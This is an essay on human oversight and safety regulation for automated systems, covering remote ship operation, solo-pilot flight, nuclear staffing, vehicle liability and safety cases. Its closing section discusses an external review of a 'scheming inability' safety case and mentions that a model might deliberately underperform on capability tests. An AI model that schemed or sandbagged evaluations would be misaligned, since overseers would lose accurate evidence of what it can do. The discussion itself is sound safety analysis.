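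Four experienced officers each watched four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the proposal. They found the explanations useful, especially with several ships nearby, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. In one encounter, three of the four evidently used their own judgement instead of deferring to the explanation, rejecting the proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the collision regulations.

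But the officers could pause and rewind the video, and the software had every ship's exact position. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help a hurried officer catch a mistake. The explanations are also biased, because the method selects only points on which the proposal is better. An officer learns that the larger turn passes farther from the other ship, but may not learn that the smaller one returns to the route sooner. An explanation that included the best argument against the proposal would be more useful to someone whose job is to challenge the software.

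Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request or only in complex encounters. That seems sensible, since officers who receive a paragraph about every small change of course will soon stop reading.

### Time, override and fallback

The ships code sets no figure for "ample time". The masters in the Polish survey estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. In their most stressful calls, they recalled having an average of 8.1 minutes to deal with the danger, but some masters said they needed as long as 10 minutes in an emergency. A ship travelling at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. The figures also rely on memory and come only from masters whose careers continued after these calls.

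A risk assessment that says "the operator will intervene" can fail to show that the operator has too little time to do so. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, describe a better method, commissioned by the European Maritime Safety Agency. It considers the operator's response time and workload when judging how much protection a remote operations centre provides, so a company using it can't simply assume that the operator will prevent an accident.

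An operator who decides in time also needs a control that works. The code calls for an override that is simple to use, independent of the system it controls and able to take effect immediately. On the Tern, an override command that passed through the navigation computer would fail if that computer froze. A separate control circuit avoids this, but if the command travels over the same satellite link as everything else, losing the link also disables the override. A convincing test would switch off the navigation computer and the main link, then ask the operator to steer the ship. "Immediately" refers only to taking control, since a cargo ship may need minutes to turn.

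If the override can't reach the ship, or nobody responds, the Tern has to enter its fallback state. The company has to show that this state doesn't make matters worse. Depending on the risks, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state. Holding position may be safe in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel with a tanker astern, so a company that lists "stop" as its answer to every failure meets the requirement only formally.

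Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tried to make a boat safer while it waits for a human operator. Their system uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to choose a cautious path from a set of candidates over open water or to hold position. An operator ashore can override it at once with a joystick. The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and in a live run on the water. Models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. When a scene included a fire, the system kept the boat farther from it than simple geometric rules did.

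This approach can respond to dangers that a simple monitor would not recognise, such as a flag showing that divers are in the water. But it puts a learned component in the fallback, where designers usually want the simplest equipment available. Limiting the model to candidate paths helps, although the system relies on image recognition to find open water. One live run shows that the idea works, but is far too little to establish a failure rate.

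### One operator, three ships

Remote operation saves little on wages if every ship needs its own operator. Suppose the Tern's operator also watches two sister ships. The Tern's software raises an alert because it can't resolve a crossing with a ferry two nautical miles away. The Tern and the ferry are closing at 20 knots, so they will collide in six minutes, and the Tern needs two and a half minutes to turn clear.

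At the same moment, one of the sister ships raises an identical alert. The operator deals with the Tern first. The step times in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Time needed | Tern: finished at | Sister ship: finished at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the alert and open the ship's display | 15 s | 0:15 | 2:35 |
| Understand the traffic | 90 s | 1:45 | 4:05 |
| Decide what to do | 30 s | 2:15 | 4:35 |
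| Send the command | 5 s | 2:20 | 4:40 |
| Turn clear | 150 s | 4:50 | 7:10 |
| Collision if nobody acts | | 6:00 | 6:00 |

The Tern gets clear with 70 seconds to spare, but the sister ship would need 70 seconds more than it has. The operator works at the same speed in both cases and makes no mistake. The masters in the survey took an average of 3.1 minutes to respond and understand the situation in their most stressful calls. If the operator took that long, even the Tern would finish its turn about 10 seconds too late. The masters had to walk to the bridge, though, and a remote operator is already at a desk.

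Raising alerts at 2.4 nautical miles instead of 2 would give the operator just enough time for both ships but would also produce more false alarms. The operator could instead pass the second alert to a colleague. If the handover took 30 seconds, the sister ship would still have 40 seconds to spare. The code calls for workstations that can sort alerts by ship and delegate them, but this only works if the colleague isn't busy with three ships of their own.

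Overlapping alerts may be frequent enough to plan for. Suppose each of three ships raises an alert at random, once every 10 hours on average, and each alert occupies the operator for 140 seconds. The chance that one of the other two ships raises an alert during that time is 2 × 140/36,000, or about 0.8%. Three ships raise about 2,600 alerts a year, so roughly 20 would be interrupted by another. The real number could be much higher, because fog or a failed data link can affect all three ships at once.

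In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people supervising vessels in a simulator. Each participant supervised either one vessel or three, and had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Some had decision-support software. In one event the automation handed over control, and in another the operator had to notice the problem and take over. Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support.

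Half of the participants were navigators and half played video games, and neither group did better overall. This raises doubts about the code's requirement that remote operators hold qualifications at least equal to a seafarer's, but the experiment covered short interventions and did not test everything a ship's officer knows. Monitoring for 30 minutes instead of 5 made people more bored but had only minor effects on performance, which is little evidence of how they would perform in the third hour of a night watch. The five factors had two settings each, making 32 combinations, so the experiment provides much better evidence about each factor separately than about particular combinations, such as three vessels with only 20 seconds to act.

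The code sets no maximum number of ships per person, but a centre needs a staffing document for each ship and an approved plan for sharing watches among them. *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission by Germany and several co-sponsors, noted that IMO had accepted in principle that one master might be responsible for several ships. IMO had not discussed the conditions in detail, and the draft suggested leaving them to the experience-building phase. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Until there is one, flag states have good reason to start with one ship per operator and to require trials with simultaneous alerts before allowing more.

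### Smaller crews in cockpits and control rooms

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a different way to save on staff, by having one pilot fly alone during the cruise on a long flight while the other sleeps. This is called extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO. EASA commissioned a study of whether it could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the study's literature reviews, large survey and experiments in two simulators.

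In the experiment on fatigue, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Waking the other pilot does not solve this immediately, since earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The experiment found no effect of grogginess on how crews performed after a rest ended early, but it had few participants.

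Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe the other experiment, run in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. In one scenario a passenger's illness gradually worsened, and in the other the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. The resting pilot returned about two minutes after the call but was not allowed to act or join decisions until 15 minutes after waking.

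Most participants found the 15-minute rule hard to follow, and several considered it unrealistic, particularly when the resting pilot was the captain. In one case, the pilot flying alone made a mistake choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. The resting pilots had not slept, so real crews might have more trouble.

A second pilot also notices if the first becomes ill. One simulation study found that noticing takes 90 seconds on average, and EASA's researchers found no instrument that could detect as many kinds of incapacitation as a colleague can. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on an oxygen mask.

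IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, quotes the study's conclusion that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The federation has an interest in keeping two pilots on duty, but the conclusion comes from EASA's contractors. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency had already postponed its decision from 2027. The manufacturers had not shared details of some cockpit systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot, so a better design could still change the result.

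The NRC has traditionally set reactor staffing with a fixed table, which requires at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift at a site with one operating reactor. Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for licensing reactors, replaces the table with a staffing plan that the applicant has to justify. Under the text the NRC proposed in October 2024, the applicant must support the plan with analyses and tests of the work people will do.

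The proposal also creates a category of reactors that can keep the public safe in an accident without human action. The companies running them could train and test their own operators under a general licence, so the NRC would no longer examine each operator. Operators would still need to receive live plant data and be able to shut down the reactor from wherever they work.

This approach deals with the capability gap more directly than a fixed number does, because it bases the number of people on what the plant needs them to do. In 2021, after simulator tests with crews, the NRC had already accepted NuScale's plan for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. Those reactors cool themselves after a shutdown, which gives the operators time that the Tern's operator doesn't have. The weak point is the claim that no human action is necessary. If the analysis behind that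 claim missed a possible accident, the plant would have fewer people to deal with it, and the NRC would not have tested them itself.

### Handing over command

A change of command can fail if the person taking over doesn't understand the situation, or if each person thinks the other is in control. The ships code calls for enough time, resources and procedures for a new master to become familiar with the ship and the remote operations centre. It also requires that only one location can control the ship at a time, and that displays on board and ashore show which one. The ship must remain under control throughout the transfer.

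EASA's study shows why the content of the briefing matters. Current guidance for a pilot taking a short rest calls for an adequate briefing but does not specify what to cover. In the fatigue experiment, crews found it hard to work as a team again after a rest ended early, partly because one pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. The crews had no set procedure for the briefing, so the difficulty might be fixable. Rutten and colleagues recommend a systematic review of the flight, with displays that summarise what has changed.

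Checklists help, but people can complete them without understanding the situation. A new master of the Tern could click "accept" on 20 items in half a minute. It would be better to have the new master describe the traffic, the ship's state and the next planned manoeuvre, and to relieve the old master only if the description is correct. In an emergency there may be no time for this, so the old master should deal with the immediate danger before starting the briefing.

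### Practice without automation

The code extends ships' drills to the people in remote operations centres, but it does not specify how often an operator should steer a ship without the automated navigation system. American reactor operators, by contrast, must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and they take an operating test every year. The test is the more valuable requirement, because an operator could spend all those shifts watching automation work.

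Practice also has to cover the right skills. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a simulator study of 16 airline pilots who flew without their usual automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. The Tern's officers would therefore benefit more from an exercise with an unannounced error in the position display than from an hour of manual steering in calm water.

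Practice on a real ship carries some risk, and the automated system may be the safer navigator on most days. Simulators avoid that risk and let operators practise rare failures every week. But a drill held on the same day each month with the same broken sensor mainly tests whether operators remember the previous drill.

### Stopping the operation

A remote operator who has the information, the time and a working override may still hesitate to use the override. Stopping the Tern could delay its cargo and anger the customer. If 19 of 20 stops turn out to have been unnecessary, the operator may become known for costing the company money, even though the other stop prevented a collision.

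The older rules on the master's authority protect against this pressure, and the ships code keeps them. But they protect only the master, and a watch officer may be the first to see the danger. The code also allows a separate company to run the remote operations centre, so that officer may not work for the shipowner. The company's procedures should give every operator the right to stop or slow the ship without asking first, and forbid punishment for a stop made in good faith. US law already prohibits nuclear employers from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns.

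Experiments provide little evidence on this measure, because a volunteer in a simulator loses nothing by stopping a ship. Regulators could instead look at how operators behave at work. If a centre has recorded no unnecessary stops in a year, its software may be excellent, or its operators may be afraid to intervene. Operators are unlikely to use a written right to stop if their bonuses depend on punctual arrivals.

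### Logs that show what was possible

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, while the ships code's minimum is 30 days. Da Luz considers such records part of human control, because investigators need to know what the person did and whether they could realistically have intervened.

In the example of the three ships, a log from the sister ship alone would show that the operator took 4 minutes and 40 seconds to order a turn. Only a record of the whole workstation would show that the operator spent the first half of that time saving the Tern. The log should therefore include what was on the screen, the delay on the data link and every other alert open at the time.

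Incomplete logs can do harm because a record that the operator "acknowledged" an alert may look like proof of human control, even if the operator had three seconds to understand it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Near misses are often more useful than accidents because there are more of them. Da Luz wants IMO's experience-building phase to study failed interventions, late overrides, competing alerts and transfers of command, not just count voyages without casualties. That would require companies to save near-miss data before the 30 days run out, and governments to protect operators who report near misses.

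### Making the company responsible instead

Some emergencies, like the last seconds in Tempe, leave no time for these measures to work. Critics of human oversight argue that in such cases the law should hold the company responsible instead of naming a human supervisor. The company chose the sensors, tested the software and decided how many people to employ, so it can prevent the next accident in ways an operator cannot.

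Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows this reasoning. Every authorised self-driving vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The vehicle can signal that person to take over, but it must allow enough time, and the immunity ends only after that period. If a vehicle has no one in that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

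The regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. Companies that hide or falsify safety information commit a crime, and their senior managers may too. Unlike prosecuting a driver, this liability gives people with power over the design a personal reason to be honest about what the vehicle can do.

However, moving responsibility does not by itself make the vehicle stop sooner. A company might treat fines as a cost of business and remove a human who could have prevented some accidents. In shipping, many owners place each ship in a separate company with few other assets. Suing that company after a collision may achieve little unless the law also requires insurance or proof of financial strength, as the British Act does for self-driving vehicles.

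The law of the sea rules out a full transfer of responsibility, because every ship needs a master and somebody has to carry out the duty of rescue. But a flag state can divide responsibility according to the time available. On the open sea, where the Tern's operator has six minutes and one alert, the company can count on human intervention as a layer of protection if trials show it works. In a crowded harbour with 20 seconds to react, the company should have to show that the ship is safe without human intervention, and investigators should not blame the master for failing to do something nobody could have done in that time.

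## What the choices reveal about safety philosophy

A flag state that counts the Tern's operator as a layer of protection has a view of what makes a ship safe that a regulator of reactors or cars might not share. Regulators usually certify a system if it reduces the risk of particular losses to an acceptable level. But they differ greatly in how they decide this and what evidence they require, as the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson points out in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). AI makes these differences more important, because some kinds of evidence are much easier than others to produce for a neural network.

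The table compares five fields on four questions, with one provision or decision as evidence for each answer.

| Field | Set rules or argument? | Main source of confidence | What must a new system achieve? | Are people the last protection or a source of error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Both: fixed heights for guard rails, but a goal of "adequate situational awareness" for autonomous ships | Surveys and full-scale trials | SOLAS equivalents must be "at least as effective" | Last protection: the master has overriding authority |
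| Aviation | Broad goals, which companies usually meet through detailed standards | Process: 71 objectives for the most critical software | Fixed targets, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | Mostly last protection, but Autoland acts if the pilot cannot |
| Nuclear | Argument in Britain, more detailed rules in the United States | Independent barriers, such as automatic shutdown | In Britain, risk as low as reasonably practicable | Both: operators need a licence, but automatic shutdown does not wait for them |
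| Road | Mostly rules in the United States, such as the foot control for brakes | Measured performance, such as stopping distance | Zoox had to match the overall safety of compliant cars | Often a source of error: the gear display exists to prevent drivers' mistakes |
| Medical | Set procedures, but the FDA recommends safety cases for infusion pumps | Measured performance, such as the pass marks in a change plan | "Substantial equivalence" to a device on the market | Last protection: removing a radiologist's check takes a new submission |

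These are tendencies, and most fields have exceptions. US vehicle standards, for example, specify hardware, but the international standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, requires a safety case (Hobbs, 2015, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*).

### British and American nuclear rules

The contrast between rules and argument is clearest within the nuclear industry. British nuclear sites operate under 36 licence conditions, most of which leave the method to the operator. Condition 23, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The operator has to propose a design and persuade the regulator that it is safe. This approach suits a regulator that oversees sites as varied as power stations, waste stores and fuel factories, since detailed rules for all of them would be very long. In *Clear, Compelling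 Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

The NRC specifies more in advance than the British regulator does. Its long-standing rule on emergency cooling limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and sets conditions for the models that operators use to show they can stay below that limit. An American applicant therefore knows what to calculate but has little room to propose a neural network instead. A British applicant could argue for one but would have no settled practice to follow, and the regulator would need the expertise to find flaws in a new argument.

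Neither country uses a single approach throughout. ONR explains that only legal duties qualified by the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" are goal-setting in this way. For example, a British plant operator cannot justify exceeding the legal limit on a worker's radiation dose by arguing that compliance is not reasonably practicable. In the United States, the NRC's optional guides and Part 53 staffing plans leave applicants some choice of method.

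### Process, performance and barriers

Aviation regulators rely most on a disciplined process, so a learned component disrupts their methods more than it disrupts the FDA's, even with EASA's learning assurance.

Medicine has long relied on measured results. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they work, because they could see that patients slept and woke up. A neural network that finds bleeds for reasons nobody can explain is therefore less of a break with tradition in medicine than it would be in aviation. This may partly explain why the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices while aviation regulators are still settling what evidence to require. Another reason is that a doctor usually reviews the output, and one mistake seldom harms hundreds of people at once.

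Nuclear regulators can accept more uncertainty about a component if independent barriers contain its failures. With AI, however, a barrier may depend on the same faulty sensor as the network. Relying on process or testing has other weaknesses, since a good development process may still produce a bad network and a test may leave out the conditions that matter. Regulators therefore have good reason to require more than one kind of evidence for a dangerous function.

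### As safe as before, or as safe as practicable

Under an equivalence test, a camera passes if it detects boats as well as a sailor does. British law often requires more. An operator must reduce risk until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed.

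Suppose a second sensor on a machine would reduce a worker's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 a year for 25 years, preventing 0.0025 deaths on average. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £5,000. A sensor that costs £20,000 would fail a simple cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the operator might still have to buy it, because a cost four times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The law sets no fixed multiple for gross disproportion, but the operator could almost certainly refuse a sensor that costs £1 million, or 200 times the benefit.

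The requirement to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) changes the argument about which baseline to use. Cameras that only match a sailor on watch are not enough if keeping the sailor alongside them would prevent more collisions at a reasonable cost. NHTSA, by contrast, said it had no authority to demand more than equal safety from Zoox.

American nuclear law also weighs costs, but it puts more of the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas a British operator has to show why it should not make a safety improvement. Under the NRC's backfitting rule, the agency generally has to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would increase protection substantially and enough to justify its cost, unless the plant needs the change for adequate protection.

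ALARP is hard to apply to AI because the calculation needs an estimate of risk, and nuclear regulators say no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. Operators usually start from established good practice instead, but little exists for AI yet. For now, ALARP works best for choosing between designs. An operator may be able to show that adding a conventional backup is safer without knowing exactly how often the AI component fails.

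### People as protection and as a source of error

British reactor designers have long followed a rule of thumb that safety should not depend on an operator's action in the first 30 minutes after a fault. This protects the plant from hurried mistakes, but the plant still relies on operators once they have had time to think. Verma and Williams worry that this later role is disappearing. They suspect that a vision of plants with no human safety role is driving the adoption of AI in the nuclear industry.

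The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel describes two schools of thought. "Safety-I" tries to prevent things from going wrong, often by limiting variation in what people do, while "Safety-II" studies how people adapt so that things usually go right. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. The 30-minute rule supports her to some extent, since its designers asked what people could do in the time available and did not have to decide whether people were good or bad for safety in general. That is also the right question to ask about the Tern.

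### A safety case for an insulin pump

A safety case sets out the reasons for trusting a system in a form that other people can challenge. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) gives the example of an insulin pump, where the main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Each term needs a definition. The design document defines the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the company has made the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

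The company's hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, so the main claim rests on three smaller claims that the company has adequately addressed each of these risks. The company divides these claims further until it can support each one directly with evidence. For low blood sugar, that evidence might include tests showing that the pump stops at a maximum dose.

Hawkins then looks for reasons why the argument might be wrong.

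| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Show how the company keeps the document accurate |
| Someone may modify the pump | Cite tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in an unplanned way | Collect evidence that they follow the guide |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Show how the company compiled it, and monitor pumps in use for new hazards |
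| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which are not in the log | Add the hazard to the log |

The last challenge is counter-evidence because it describes something that has already happened. After updating the log, the company needs to add a fourth claim, that it has adequately addressed the risk of allergy, and support it with evidence about the pump's materials. The response about tampering also deserves review, because the testers' failure to modify the pump doesn't show that nobody else could.

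Some challenges give a reason to think a claim is false, as the allergy reports give a reason to think the log is incomplete. Others only show that the evidence supports the claim less well than it seemed to, as when a reviewer discovers that a runway detector's 10,000 test images came from 20 landings.

### The Nimrod and its paperwork

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had described it as safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

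In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the original manufacturers had written the Nimrod's safety case. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. He called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argued that a system was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

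The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson has long made this criticism, and Hobbs cites research suggesting that a safety case free of such bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to write. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases and reject the charge that companies write them only after development is over, but they accept that confirmation bias is a real risk.

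*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) finds little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Practitioners who write safety cases for a living are not neutral judges. But nobody has run a controlled trial of prescriptive regulation either, so the lack of proof for safety cases is not a reason to prefer prescriptive rules.

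Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when engineers use them properly. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and a new name, "risk cases". Hawkins wants developers to look for challenges to the argument each time they add a level to it, while they can still change the design, and to record how they answered those challenges.

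*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more adversarial remedy for advanced AI. Reviewers would consider a risk case alongside the safety case, in effect putting the AI system "on trial". Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases. But those risk cases, proposed by Haddon-Cave, were meant to replace safety cases with a single document that had a better name and focus. Clymer and colleagues want a second document that argues the other side, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against their idea.

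Haddon-Cave's wish for safety cases written in-house is compatible with the need for outside critics. The people who know the equipment should write the case, and people with nothing to gain from its approval should try to find flaws in it.

### When nothing breaks

Even an honest safety case can miss an accident if it covers only component failures. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander during its descent in December 1999. Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, describes the likely sequence, in which no component failed. The lander's legs unfolded 40 metres above the ground, and the movement caused the touchdown sensors to send a brief signal. The software then shut down the engines, as its requirements specified, and the lander hit the surface at about 50 mph.

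Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* describes such accidents as failures of control. In her model, engineers first identify the constraints that keep a system safe. They then ask how each level of the system, from the software and its operators up to managers and regulators, enforces those constraints, and what information it needs to do so. For the lander, one constraint was that the software must control the speed of descent until the craft reached the ground. The software did not enforce it because it registered sensor noise as a landing.

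The two ships in fog from the discussion of Rule 5 could collide in the same way. Every sensor works, but nobody has made sure that both ships act on the same rule. Multiplying component failure rates would not reveal this risk, because no component fails.

Leveson also argues that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure how reliable a valve is, but cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing the plant around it. Similarly, a boat detector that works well on a slow ferry may give a fast cargo ship too little time to turn, so a supplier cannot certify it once as safe for every ship.

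Leveson's approach also makes it harder to end an investigation at the person closest to the accident. In 1994, American fighters shot down American helicopters over northern Iraq. The official report listed the helicopter pilots' use of the wrong radio frequency in the chain of events. Leveson cites an independent account that the pilots were following orders, because their commander had made an exception to the frequency rule to deal with another safety concern.

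This approach has no obvious stopping point, because almost anything, including a company's budget or a regulator's staffing, can affect control of a hazard. The analysis also doesn't produce a failure rate that a regulator can compare with a target. It is best for finding dangers that the usual calculations leave out, but those calculations are still necessary for valves and pumps that break.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

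Unlike a boat detector, which has one job, the large AI models behind chatbots and coding agents can do thousands, for users their developers never meet. Several developers and governments are interested in safety cases for these models. Buhl and colleagues divide such a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In one sketch, their objective is a less than 1 in 10 million chance per year that the system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule used for the runway detector, showing this from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event, so the safety case would depend almost entirely on the argument.

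Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer can make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. They expect developers to move through these in roughly that order as models become more capable.

Google DeepMind published an argument of the first kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its earlier models, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months trying to defeat the argument. They found that it did not define "severe harm", and that "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000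 employees. The tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use, partly because the company had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed on them.

One premise of the safety case was that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers answered with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, while the safety case was about deliberate harm. But a scheming model might be able to cause harm in the same way, so the CrowdStrike example weakens the premise. In fairness to Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document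 to make a decision or meant it only as research.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such gaps are hard to close. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot list all the hazards at the design stage. Often there is no certified older system to compare it with. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, so the company's evidence describes a version that is no longer running.

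Feakins and colleagues blame some of the difficulty on how AI researchers have borrowed the method. Most AI safety cases concentrate on tests of a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer could likewise record why it left certain material out of the training data or chose a design whose reasoning is easier to monitor.

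They also suggest that ALARP could help with risks of human extinction, where even a tiny probability seems to make the expected harm infinite. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate, and ALARP would forbid deployment. The principle works only if someone first puts a finite value on the harm and decides how much risk is tolerable, which is a political decision that engineers can't make alone.

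### For and against the nuclear analogy

Supporters of borrowing from nuclear and aviation safety have a good argument about the burden of proof. Under the approach Buhl and colleagues describe, reviewers assume a system is unsafe until its developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. Neither this assumption nor independent review requires AI to resemble a reactor. Six part-time reviewers found serious problems in Google DeepMind's safety case with very little help from the company.

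One argument against the analogy is that the older industries became safe under conditions that general-purpose AI lacks. A reactor stays in one place, runs on well-understood physics and does one job, and its operators learn from one another's accidents. General-purpose AI has no comparable record of serious accidents, and developers may replace a model before investigators have learned much from its failures. Even for AI inside nuclear plants, Verma and Williams doubt that traditional safety cases can provide the certainty the industry needs. Safety cases borrowed from older industries could then give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies, as the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did.

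*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them concern weapons and arms control more than power station safety. Critics point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. For example, if a policy worked for nuclear technology because inspectors could count fuel rods, it is useful to learn that the same policy would fail for software.

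Nuclear and aviation safety methods that depend on a fixed system, such as failure rates and comparison with an older design, transfer badly to a general-purpose model. Habits such as stating a claim precisely, inviting outsiders to attack it and reporting near misses transfer much better. A company can also reduce the problem by limiting what the model does. The vision-language model that chose cautious paths for a boat in harbour came from general-purpose AI, but it had one job, a short list of actions and an operator with a joystick. A safety case for that boat could have a definite scope, as long as the company keeps the same version of the model and repeats its tests before installing a new one.
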